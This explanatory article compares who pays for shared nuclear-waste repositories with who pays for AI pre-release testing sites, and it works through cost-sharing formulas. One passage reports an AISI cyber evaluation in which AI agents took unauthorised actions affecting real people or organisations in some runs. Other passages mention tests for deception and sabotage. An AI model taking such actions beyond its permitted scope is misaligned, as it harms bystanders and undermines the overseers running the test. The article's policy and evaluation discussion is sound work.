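# Jointly funded shared facilities for hazardous technologies: who pays, how costs are divided, and linkage to other programmes

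## What a shared facility for a hazardous technology is

A shared facility for a hazardous technology is a single installation that serves several users of the technology and has more than one funder. Most of the experience with such facilities comes from nuclear waste, which every reactor operator produces and few could afford to bury alone. Secure sites for testing advanced AI models before release are a newer candidate. In both cases, people disagree about who should pay, in what shares and on what conditions, and about who has to live near the site.

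In October 2026 the Finnish government licensed a company named Posiva to run the world's first permanent disposal site for spent nuclear fuel, at Olkiluoto in western Finland. The site may take at most 6,500 tonnes of used fuel, all from the country's two nuclear power plants, in about 3,300 canisters, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026). Posiva belongs to the two electricity companies that run those plants. TVO owns 60% and Fortum 40%, according to ABC Color's *Finlandia autoriza la apertura del primer almacén permanente de residuos nucleares* (2026), which puts the cost at roughly €1 billion (Posiva has not published a figure). TVO began looking for a site by itself in the 1980s, and a law later made Fortum its partner. NS Energy's *Spent Nuclear Fuel* recounts that the Finnish parliament banned the export and import of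 spent fuel in 1994, and Fortum then joined the project.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, runs the other kind of installation. Its staff spent five months building a simulated company network, named Zero Energy, where they can watch an AI model attempt a break-in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra got in on all 12 attempts and that a typical attempt cost $168. AISI serves several users, since it tests models from several companies, but it meets only half of the definition because taxpayers fund it. AISI gives its budget as £66 million per financial year.

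### Spent fuel, storage and disposal

Spent fuel is nuclear fuel that operators have removed from a reactor after use. It is hot and highly radioactive. Most countries store it until disposal, the US congressional audit office GAO noted in July 2026, though some, including France, reprocess it for further use. The fuel first goes into a deep pool of water, which cools it and blocks the radiation. Once it is cool enough, operators can move it to sealed canisters inside dry casks on the power plant's grounds, as American Action Forum's *Can U.S. Nuclear Waste Management Keep Up With the Nuclear Renaissance* explains. Finnish fuel spends 20 to 50 years in pools before disposal, according to OKdiario's *Nadie lo había hecho antes*, which cites the national regulator.

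Pools and casks are interim storage. They keep the fuel at the surface for decades until a repository, a deep underground facility for permanent disposal, can take it. The repository at Olkiluoto is about 430 metres down. Each canister there has a cast-iron core inside five centimetres of copper. The clay around the canister swells when wet and closes the gap to the rock.

The United States has no repository for its spent fuel, which Rampal (2026) puts at about 95,000 metric tons. In 2021 the GAO counted 75 operating or closed plants in 33 states with spent fuel on site, and estimated that the stock was growing by about 2,000 tons a year. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, judged in *Managing the Nation's Commercial High-Level Radioactive Waste* (1985) that plants could probably keep storing fuel on site until a repository was ready, and that safety did not require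 a central surface store. The case for a shared store therefore has to rest largely on cost, the wishes of the towns that now hold the fuel, and promises the government has made.

Those promises concern ownership. An American power company owns its spent fuel until the federal Department of Energy takes title to it, and the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 required the department to start removing fuel from reactor sites by 31 January 1998. The department missed that date, and the power companies sued for their extra storage costs. By 2019 they had received $7.4 billion in damages, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Civilian Nuclear Waste Disposal* (2019). In Finland, the state takes responsibility only after Posiva has filled and closed the repository, which it expects to do in the 2120s. A late repository therefore costs the Finnish companies money, whereas the US government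 has paid much of the cost of delay in the United States.

### Frontier models and testing before release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model, usually a large language model, that is among the most capable of its time. This definition comes from *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study from a British defence institute that Google supported. The company that trains the model is its developer, and an outside person or body that tests it is an evaluator.

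Evaluators who examine a model before release check whether it has dangerous abilities, such as helping to develop biological weapons or automating a cyberattack. They also check whether it tends, for example, to deceive users or sabotage tasks. In other tests, they try to break the model's safeguards or measure how much it would actually help a malicious person.

Much of this work requires dangerous material. Developers normally surround a model with filters that block harmful requests, and an evaluator who leaves them on learns more about the filters than about the model. According to NIST's May 2026 notice, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently give CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, models with safeguards reduced or removed. The centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were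 still unreleased, and its agreements with developers allow for work in classified settings.

The most sensitive item is the weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's permission or filters. Hurel and colleagues describe three levels of access. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send requests and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal workings, and sometimes the ability to retrain it on new data. White-box access gives the evaluator everything, including the weights. Each level allows more rigorous testing than the last, but a leak would do more damage. The study covers private evaluators and excludes government bodies, but the weights would presumably be as valuable to a thief in either place.

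Testing can also do harm outside the site. In July 2026 AISI ran a cyber evaluation with open internet access deliberately switched on and the developers' filters switched off, as AISI later explained. According to CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment*, AI agents took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs, and AISI contained the incident within about an hour. Such a test site is itself hazardous, which is part of why it is discussed here alongside a nuclear store.

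### Why users share

The plainest reason is high fixed cost, meaning cost that hardly changes with the number of users. Posiva needed a shaft, tunnels and a plant for sealing canisters before it could bury the first one, and the construction took more than twenty years. A second power company adds canisters and some tunnel, but it does not need a second shaft. On the AI side, twelve attempts on Zero Energy at $168 each come to about $2,000, which is trivial beside five months of specialists' time. (The $168 covers the model's computing and nothing else.)

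Unlike the rock at Olkiluoto, an AI facility's tests go out of date as models improve, so the facility has to keep rebuilding them and its fixed cost recurs every year or so. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into Zero Energy, but two did so before the end of the year. Anyone planning to pay for a testing facility with a single large contribution at the start is probably overlooking this recurring cost.

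Experts are also scarce. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes how AISI built its network with the American security company SpecterOps, and how the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. If every developer wanted its own network of this quality, they would be competing to hire the same few people. Posiva likewise worked with the Swedish waste agency to develop the weld for its canister lids.

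Sharing can also reduce the number of dangerous sites. One repository could in time replace dozens of scattered stores, and one trusted test site could spare AI developers from giving their model weights to half a dozen evaluators. But fresh spent fuel would still have to cool in a pool beside the reactor, so a central store can permanently empty a site only where the reactor has closed. The fuel also has to be transported to the central store. A single building that holds the weights of several frontier models would be a much more attractive target than any one evaluator's office, so sharing improves security only if the shared site is better protected than the places it replaces.

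The last reason, comparable results, matters far more for testing than for storage. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on Zero Energy every time, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. These results can be compared because all three models faced the same network. A common method also saves developers effort. When Scale AI, a US company, agreed to design tests with CAISI's predecessor, it said developers would be able to test a model once and share the results with institutes in several countries.

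### Why sharing is hard

When a facility benefits everyone, each beneficiary has an incentive to let the others pay for it, which economists call free riding. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues) applies the idea to AI: a company bears the full cost of its own safety measures but gets only part of the benefit, and it gains from other companies' measures whether or not it pays for any. If enough companies act on these incentives, their total spending falls short of what would be best for all of them.

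Excluding those who do not pay, the usual remedy for free riding, is a weak threat when the technology is hazardous. If a repository operator turns away a power company's spent fuel, the fuel stays in a storage pool and people living nearby bear the risk. If an evaluator refuses to test a model because its developer has not paid, the developer may release it untested. Refusal therefore harms bystanders at least as much as the free rider. This is a strong argument for making payment compulsory, although it does not settle who should have to pay.

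Users also differ in how much they need. A company with two old reactors will not accept the same bill as one with a growing fleet, and a developer that releases one model a year will not want to pay as much as one that releases ten.

A repository also concentrates the danger in one place while benefiting everyone who gets rid of waste. When the Obama administration moved in 2010 to withdraw the licence application for Yucca Mountain, the repository site in Nevada that Congress chose in 1987, Nevada strongly supported the withdrawal, and states that had expected to send their waste there objected. An AI test site fits this pattern less well. The people whom AISI's agents affected in July were not its neighbours, so a town near such a site may have little more to fear from it than a town on another continent.

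Finally, these facilities outlast the budgets that pay for them. Posiva plans to bury no more than 60 canisters a year. At that pace 3,300 canisters would take 55 years, and the company expects to need until the 2120s, half a century after its present licence expires in 2070. Legislatures mostly set budgets one year at a time. As of 2019, Congress had given Yucca Mountain no new money since the 2010 budget, though the law still named it as the only candidate site.

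### Public goods, club goods and services sold by use

How serious a problem free riding is depends on whether the supplier can keep people who do not pay from using what the facility supplies, and on whether one person's use leaves less for others.

Something is a public good if people can't be kept from using it and one person's use doesn't leave less for others. Blomquist and colleagues give a stable climate and the eradication of a disease as examples. After the Zero Energy results, the National Cyber Security Centre warned British organisations to revisit their risk assessments. That advice is a smaller example, because any firm can act on it without paying and without leaving less for others.

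A club good is one that the supplier can close to outsiders but that members can use without crowding each other. The Olkiluoto repository nearly fits this definition. It takes spent fuel only from its two owners, and while there is room, TVO's canisters do not displace Fortum's. But its capacity is limited to 6,500 tonnes, so space would run short if a third company joined.

Economists would call a service sold by use a private good, because non-payers are excluded and each customer takes up capacity. The company Waste Control Specialists proposed a surface store in Texas on this basis. The Department of Energy would pay the company to keep spent fuel there for up to 40 years, with possible extensions.

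One facility can supply more than one of these. Testing a product before release gives its developer a private report, which an evaluator could sell. The test may also warn the public, and nobody can sell that warning. People who want developers to pay tend to be thinking of the report, while people who want taxpayers to pay are thinking of the warning.

### Four decisions

One of four matters that anyone setting up a shared facility has to settle is where the money will come from. A levy is a compulsory charge on the users of a technology, set by law and tied to some measure of use. American nuclear plants, for instance, paid a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour towards disposal until 2014. The proceeds may go into a segregated fund, which is kept apart from the general budget and may be spent only on a stated purpose. In Finland, Fortum pays into such a fund, the Nuclear Waste Management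 Fund, according to a government notice reprinted by IEU Monitoring (2024). An appropriation is a legislature's permission to spend a stated sum in a stated year. A programme may need both a fund and an appropriation, as the American one does, and then money can sit in the fund while nobody has permission to spend it.

Another is how to divide the cost. Some of it is easy to assign. A canister filled with TVO's fuel, for example, is TVO's expense. But the plant that seals canisters for both TVO and Fortum is a joint cost, meaning that it can't be traced to a single user, so the partners have to agree on a rule for dividing it.

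Linkage is a legal or financial rule that makes one programme's progress depend on another's. American law bars the Department of Energy from building its own surface store for nuclear waste unless the Yucca Mountain repository is making progress. Waste Control Specialists argued that a private store in Texas would be exempt from this rule.

The remaining decision is where to put the facility. The host is the community, state or country in which it stands. The municipality of Eurajoki approved Posiva's choice of Olkiluoto in 1999. Nevada never accepted Yucca Mountain, and its refusal affected the other decisions. The Obama administration stopped the project, largely because of Nevada's opposition. In 2013 a federal court found the department's remaining plans too vague to show what disposal would cost and ordered the department to stop collecting the levy, which had been bringing in about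 $750 million a year.

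## Three views on who should pay: users, taxpayers or the industry together

The money for a shared facility can come from a levy on the companies that use the hazardous technology, from taxpayers, or from the same companies acting together as owners. Companies pay under both a levy and joint ownership, but under a levy an independent or public body holds the money and decides what to build and whom to hire, while joint owners make those decisions themselves. In the AI debate, the "users" who would pay are the developers, because they need the tests before they release a model.

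### Users pay a levy

Under the polluter-pays principle, whoever causes pollution should pay to prevent and control it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted the principle in 1972, and the governments at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio endorsed a version of it. In the OECD's version, polluters were to pay for the measures that public authorities required of them, without subsidies, so that a subsidised factory in one country could not undercut an unsubsidised one elsewhere. It did not require polluters to compensate for all the harm they caused.

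One argument for making users pay is fairness, since a household that heats with gas has no obvious reason to pay for burying someone else's spent reactor fuel. The other is that a power company that has to pay for disposal will include the cost in the price of its electricity, which lets customers and investors compare nuclear power fairly with its rivals. If taxpayers cover disposal, nuclear power looks cheaper than it is, and companies will tend to build too much of it.

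The American levy of a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour put this into practice. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 90% of the time generates about 7.9 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so its owner would have paid about $7.9 million a year. Electricity sold is a good basis for such a charge because burning the fuel produces electricity and waste together, and meters already record the electricity. Disposal comes decades later, and a government that waits until then to charge anyone will find that the customers have changed and some of the companies have closed.

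The closest AI counterpart is the AI Assessment Fund, proposed in July 2025 in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025). Koivula and Tlaie argue that many evaluators are small organisations that can come to depend on fees from the companies they examine. Charities have provided some funding, but their gifts are unpredictable and too small. Under the plan, developers would pay into the fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators, with the aim of "severing direct commercial ties between companies and assessors". An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would set entry requirements for evaluators and rotate any that had worked with a single company for too long.

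Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie estimate that this would raise roughly $10 to 50 million per company, which matches 0.05% of $19 billion ($9.5 million) and of $100 billion ($50 million). But $19 billion to $100 billion is the range of top companies' capital spending, apparently for all purposes, so the charge would raise less from any company that also spends heavily on things other than general-purpose AI. On their estimate, five companies would raise between $50 million and $250 million. AISI's £66 million a year falls towards the bottom of that range.

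Capital spending is also a looser measure than electricity sold. A charge based on it would fall on whoever owns the data centre, so a developer that rents its computing power would pay little even if its models were the most dangerous on the market. A charge on the full cost of training, including rented computing, would solve this, but someone would have to audit the figures.

A bigger weakness is that the fund is voluntary, so it is not strictly a levy, and companies could free-ride on it. Koivula and Tlaie hope that insurers will in time offer lower premiums to companies with credible evaluations, and that stronger liability law will add to this incentive. They concede that AI risks are difficult to insure because they could be global and affect many policyholders at once. If insurers hold back, a legislature would probably have to make the payment compulsory.

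A levy would then face the objection that it reaches only companies within the legislature's jurisdiction. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said in September 2026 that the argument he hears against AI safety rules is competition with China. The same argument can be made against a levy. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) describes how investors were shaken in July when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that almost equalled the best American ones. Moonshot would not have had to pay a levy charged only to American developers.

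Supporters can answer that $1 in every $2,000 is unlikely to decide a race. A legislature could also charge for access to its market, so that Moonshot would owe the same as Google on models it sold to Americans. Charging for a model whose weights anyone can download for free would be harder, because it may have no sales to tax and its developer may have no office in the country.

### Taxpayers pay

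The warning from a test is a public good, so nobody can bill each beneficiary separately. The standard argument for funding such goods through taxes is that taxes charge everyone who benefits. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's special envoy for digital technologies, made a similar argument at a conference in October 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must*, he said that "trust should be seen as hard infrastructure" and called on every nation to build a minimum of it, with Singapore's state-backed AI Safety Institute as a model.

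In the nuclear field, taxpayers mostly pay where the state made the waste or where nobody else is left to pay. Congress funds the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository in a salt bed under New Mexico, out of the general budget. The repository takes waste from the American nuclear weapons programme, so this also fits the polluter-pays principle. More than 40 countries contributed to the steel arch over the ruined reactor at Chernobyl, through a fund at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development. The Soviet state that built the reactor no longer existed, Ukraine could not afford the arch, and the fallout of 1986 had reached much of Europe.

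Neither situation matches frontier AI, where the companies that create the hazard are private, solvent and easy to identify. The case for public money there has to rest on the public's share of the benefit or on a belief that only the state can run the tests properly.

In the United States, the most specific offer of public money came in the Great American AI Act, a House draft from June 2026. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the bill's sponsors, Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte, wanted to write CAISI into law and authorise $100 million a year for it from fiscal 2027 to 2029. CAISI has so far existed by executive decision, without formal authorisation from Congress. The draft would also have the Energy Department and two science agencies set up a testbed programme where public and private laboratories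 could evaluate AI systems together.

By Koivula and Tlaie's figures, their fund would collect $100 million from between two and ten companies. But an authorisation only sets a ceiling, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. It could appropriate less, or nothing.

Saxena reports that the sponsors split the draft into 11 bills because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. Obernolte said the bills could be recombined in time for a floor vote in December. The obligations on developers are in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which was still waiting for a hearing in September.

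Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, have proposed a testing programme in the Department of Energy that developers would have to go through before releasing an advanced AI model. The department oversees the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, so it already has secure buildings and staff with security clearances. However, it failed to start collecting the country's spent nuclear fuel in 1998.

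Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, prefers aviation as a model. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares frontier AI to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which are useful but "capable of killing large numbers of people if designed or operated poorly". He would make outside testing compulsory for models above a certain amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. The government could then block a model that posed unacceptable risks, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft.

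This view concerns who should have authority, and it is compatible with several ways of paying. Amodei accepts either a government agency as the tester or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. An agency modelled on the FAA would not have to rely on general taxation. Taxes on airline tickets and aviation fuel supply most of the FAA's budget, so American aviation safety is largely a state service that its users pay for.

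Others want governments to pay together. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the British researcher Haydn Belfield have put forward ideas for an international AI laboratory. Governments can free-ride on one another's testing just as companies can, and a joint laboratory would spread the cost. But its member states would have the same free-rider problem. They would have to agree on contributions before the laboratory could hire anyone, and also on whose officials could handle the model weights.

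International action has some political support. In September 2026 more than 20 countries and the European Union signed a declaration calling for binding international government oversight of frontier models in place of corporate self-regulation. But the White House cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told the October conference that cybersecurity could not be handed to international institutions, The Straits Times reports. Many of the leading developers are American, so an international laboratory without American cooperation would lack many of the models it most needed to test.

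Taxpayers might reasonably ask why they should pay to check the products of some of the world's richest companies. Kahn expects the White House to see the saving to taxpayers as a point in favour of an industry-funded body. A publicly funded tester is independent of the companies, but it depends on politicians and can lose its leaders to disputes within the government. CAISI's director resigned in July 2026 after about three months, and the administration had earlier replaced its original choice for the job because he once worked for Anthropic.

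The usual reply is that both problems have remedies. A statute, such as the one Trahan and Obernolte drafted, would make a testing centre harder to reshape at will. A government can also recover the cost from developers through fees while keeping control of the tests. Such fees, however, remove most of the difference between a tax-funded facility and a levy, leaving a preference for having a public body hold the money.

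### The industry builds and runs it

The companies that use a hazardous technology generally understand it best. They can also hire quickly, and because they pay the bills they have a reason to keep costs down. Finland's Posiva is the clearest success of this approach. Sweden has a similar company, SKB, owned by its nuclear power companies. In both countries the owners design the repository and manage its construction, but a state authority judges whether it is safe, and the owners pay towards future costs through a fund they do not control.

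Industry can also start inspections before any law requires them. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It grew into today's TÜV inspection bodies. Koivula and Tlaie cite this case in support of their fund, but it supports industry ownership at least as well, since private businesspeople set up the association themselves.

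Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, put forward the AI version in July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which called for an American standards body to test frontier models before release. The body could be a federally overseen partnership or a self-regulatory organisation like FINRA, the private, industry-funded body that polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). "Funding would need to be substantial and likely mostly come from industry", he wrote, because the body would need world-class staff and a lot of computing power.

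At first, developers would voluntarily share their models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. The body would decide which models counted as frontier by their scores on a set of benchmarks, and would exempt those below the threshold, such as the models of most start-ups and universities. The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter and eventually write tests that developers had never seen, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Federal agencies and the national laboratories would help with tests related to national security.

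Hassabis proposed no rule for dividing the cost. Equal shares would favour the largest companies, while shares based on revenue or the number of models tested would favour others, so the companies will probably argue about the division later.

Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) adds that Hassabis wanted the body to have a majority-independent board and hoped it would be operating before the end of the year. According to Kahn, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella endorsed the idea, and Sam Altman of OpenAI called it "thoughtful". David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration who generally opposed regulation, preferred it to direct government control. Bloomberg reported that the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had helped to develop a plan for such a body under the SEC, the only federal agency with explicit legal power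 to delegate authority to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them.

By mid-September OpenAI had confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body like the one Hassabis proposed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three now planned to go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) explains that the companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

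According to 李's Chinese account of the same reporting, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the draft order stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed it, and the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. The Authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents and accredit auditors. The working group had not decided whether the Authority should run tests itself. Some members doubted that CAISI had the resources for increasingly complex testing and wanted to add to it, but nobody had settled how the two bodies would share the work.

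The Authority will need an office and a few dozen experts, at modest cost, if it only accredits others. But if it runs tests on Zero Energy's scale, it becomes a full shared facility, and its founders will have to agree on a formula for dividing the costs.

Critics of industry ownership object that the companies would be supervising themselves, though some would accept it as a beginning. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told Kahn's readers that he understood the pragmatic argument for a voluntary start, but wanted a precise plan for making the system mandatory and independent audits of whether companies met the standards. The proposal's defenders can point to the independent majority on the board and to Hassabis's statement that formal requirements could follow quickly. That reply is weaker now than it was in July, because the Authority, as the companies planned it in September,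 has no outside regulator. A state regulator oversees the owners in Finland, and the SEC would have had a comparable role over Hassabis's body.

Rivals outside the group have a different complaint, about who would write the rules. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accepted that AI needs guardrails but accused the large American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, The Straits Times reports. 李 notes a similar worry that developers of open models could find it hard to help write standards that later apply to them. Posiva never faced this problem, because its two owners are the only companies in Finland with spent fuel to bury.

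### What antitrust law allows

Rivals who pay for a facility together also have a reason to meet, but the Sherman Act, an American antitrust law, forbids them from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A customer's lawyer could argue that an agreement to delay new models restricts output, much like an agreement among oil producers to pump less.

The question became urgent on 12 September 2026, when Amodei published an essay calling for developers to slow down together. He thought the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that sought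 new regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He feared the combination would protect them from new competitors.

By October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, as Koenig reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026). Hanley and Rao called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). In September, four consumers had already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI down. They based the complaint on the companies' own public statements, according to Stan in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026).

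Joint safety work itself has attracted much less suspicion. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes current and former officials of both parties who think existing law already leaves room for it. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered a meeting to any lab with a concern. Labs can also look to a 2014 policy statement in which the department and the Federal Trade Commission said companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats, such as the signatures of known attacks. The statement does not settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

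The existing exceptions don't settle the question either. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's advice to companies, warns that the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which reduces antitrust liability for certain joint ventures, only partly protects pacing agreements. The Justice Department was reportedly considering new guidance in the autumn. In mid-November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking contributors whether an agreement to slow the release of new capabilities needs special protection or fits within ordinary law.

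Companies therefore run fairly little risk by jointly funding a site to test their models. The arrangement becomes dangerous when the same body also decides when competitors may release their models. Hassabis's standards body would do both, since it could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs if that seemed necessary.

Without federal oversight, a purely private Standards Authority could also be more exposed to antitrust claims. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that the New York Stock Exchange's fixed commissions were immune from antitrust law, largely because the SEC had the power to supervise them. A purely private Authority could presumably not use that defence. Its founders could reduce the antitrust risk by keeping release decisions out of its remit, or by having an independent organisation handle the money. Koivula and Tlaie chose a non-profit administrator for their fund partly for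 this reason.

### Positions that mix the views

Few of the people and companies in this debate hold only one of these views. Anthropic helped plan the Standards Authority, and its chief executive wants regulation modelled on the FAA. In June, Anthropic (2026) published a policy framework that draws on all three sources of money. It would require each large developer to engage at least one qualified outside evaluator within six months of a law passing. To keep evaluators financially independent of any given developer, Anthropic recommends "providing government funding or arranging pooled funding", and mentions a common industry fund as one form of pooling.

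Under this framework, a government agency could also discourage companies from shopping around for a lenient evaluator. It could rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their published reasoning and assign highly rated ones to developers at random, particularly where the stakes are high. In the longer run, a government testing service could supplement or replace the private evaluators. A developer that favours this framework can therefore consistently support a pooled fund now and a state laboratory later.

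Under the Great American AI Act draft, a taxpayer-funded CAISI would license private verification organisations to monitor frontier models for catastrophic risk. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* compares this with the developers' proposals and finds OpenAI's the weakest on independence, because each developer would hire its own auditor. Fathom has spent two years promoting licensed verifiers, so it has a stake in the comparison, but its description of OpenAI's plan matches what the industry is doing elsewhere. Companies that signed a White House accord on AI agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. If each company picks its own, the result will be a client-pays arrangement, in which the company being examined chooses and pays its examiner.

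A test serves both the model's developer and the public, so it makes economic sense for both to contribute. But the costs do not divide between them the way the benefits do. At a site like Zero Energy nearly all the cost is fixed, so a fee that covered only the added cost of each test would leave almost the whole expense to be divided by some other rule. The three views differ mainly over who should pay this remainder.

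### Where the views part

Designing a facility raises several narrower disputes about who pays, including how to divide the bill. A levy requires a measure of use, and AI has none as convenient as the kilowatt-hour. Tax funding avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on use. Joint owners have to bargain over their shares, and a large developer can threaten to build its own test site if the others ask it to pay too much.

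Supporters of the three views also disagree about which source of funding is most reliable. Those who favour a levy want money that arrives automatically and is reserved for the facility. A legislature may not renew a tax-funded facility's budget, and members of a voluntary industry body can leave after an unwelcome result.

The proposals also differ on whether a model must pass the facility's tests before release. Hassabis and Amodei would both eventually require this of frontier models. Developers would then have a strong interest in funding the tester properly, because a staff shortage would delay their products, but they would also have a reason to press for easier tests. The AI Assessment Fund has no such condition, so a slow evaluator would not delay any release, and a dangerous model could go on sale before anyone had finished examining it.

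The three views also differ on location. Hassabis would start with one American body and hope that other countries adopt its standards. Gill wants testing capacity in every country. An international laboratory would need a host country that all its members trusted with the weights.

The sharpest disagreement is about the payer's influence over the results. Koivula and Tlaie think a developer's money is acceptable if it passes through an independent fund. Hassabis relies mainly on an independent board and federal oversight. People who prefer public money doubt that either safeguard would withstand pressure from companies with so much at stake, and they would rather accept the risk of political influence.

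## Formulas for dividing a joint cost

Since the 1930s, engineers and economists have worked on formulas for dividing the cost of shared facilities, mostly dams, runways and water pipes. The same arithmetic applies to a test site for AI models.

In this example, three AI developers, A, B and C, each need a secure site. They can build alone, in pairs or all together. The costs below are invented.

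| Developers served | Annual cost ($ million) |
|---|---|
| A | 60 |
| B | 50 |
| C | 25 |
| A and B | 80 |
| A and C | 70 |
| B and C | 60 |
| A, B and C | 90 |

Three separate sites would cost 135 and one shared site costs 90, so sharing saves 45. (All amounts in the invented examples are in millions of dollars a year.)

Each developer would pay 30 under an equal split. But C can build its own site for 25, so it would leave, and A and B would then have to pay 80 between them, or 40 each.

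Suppose the three pay in proportion to revenue instead, and A earns 60% of their combined revenue, B 35% and C 5%. A then pays 54, B 31.5 and C 4.5. Together A and B pay 85.5, but they could build a site for two for 80, so they would be better off without C.

### The core

Both failures come from ignoring what the developers could do instead. Young (1985), in *Cost Allocation*, treats the problem as a cost game, which lists the least cost of serving each possible group of users, as the table above does. A user's stand-alone cost is what it would pay to build only for itself, which is 60 for A.

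The core is the set of divisions under which no user or group of users would pay less by leaving. Let a, b and c be the three payments, which have to add up to 90. No developer may pay more than its stand-alone cost:

a ≤ 60, b ≤ 50, c ≤ 25

No pair may pay more than a site for two would cost:

a + b ≤ 80, a + c ≤ 70, b + c ≤ 60

The payments add up to 90, so C must pay at least 10 to keep the combined payment of A and B at or below 80. Similarly, B must pay at least 20 and A at least 30. The core therefore contains every division of 90 in which A pays between 30 and 60, B between 20 and 50, and C between 10 and 25. Many divisions meet these conditions, including one in which A pays 40, B 30 and C 20.

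Each developer's lower limit is its separable cost, the amount by which the total would fall if that developer were left out. Leaving out C would cut the total from 90 to 80, so C's separable cost is 10. If C pays only 4.5, the others are subsidising it. The upper limits give everyone a reason to stay, and the lower limits rule out subsidies. Young points out that the two sets of limits are equivalent when the payments exactly cover the total.

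### Separable costs and remaining benefits

The core rarely gives a single answer. To choose one, water engineers most often use a rule that charges each user its separable cost first and then divides the remainder, which is the joint cost.

In the example the separable costs are 30, 20 and 10. They add up to 60, which leaves a joint cost of 30. The next step is to find each developer's remaining benefit, meaning its stand-alone cost minus its separable cost. This is 60 − 30 = 30 for A, 50 − 20 = 30 for B and 25 − 10 = 15 for C. Dividing the joint cost in the proportions 30 : 30 : 15 adds 12 to A's bill, 12 to B's and 6 to C's. The final bills are 42, 32 and 16, and they lie in the core. (If the site is worth less to a developer than its stand-alone cost, engineers use the lower figure.)

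The rule grew out of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal agency that Congress created in 1933 to develop an American river basin. A single dam could improve navigation, hold back floods and generate power. The law, reproduced in govinfo's *Allocation and charge of value and cost of plants to particular objects*, required the TVA's board to decide how much of the cost to charge to each purpose, so the "users" in this case were purposes.

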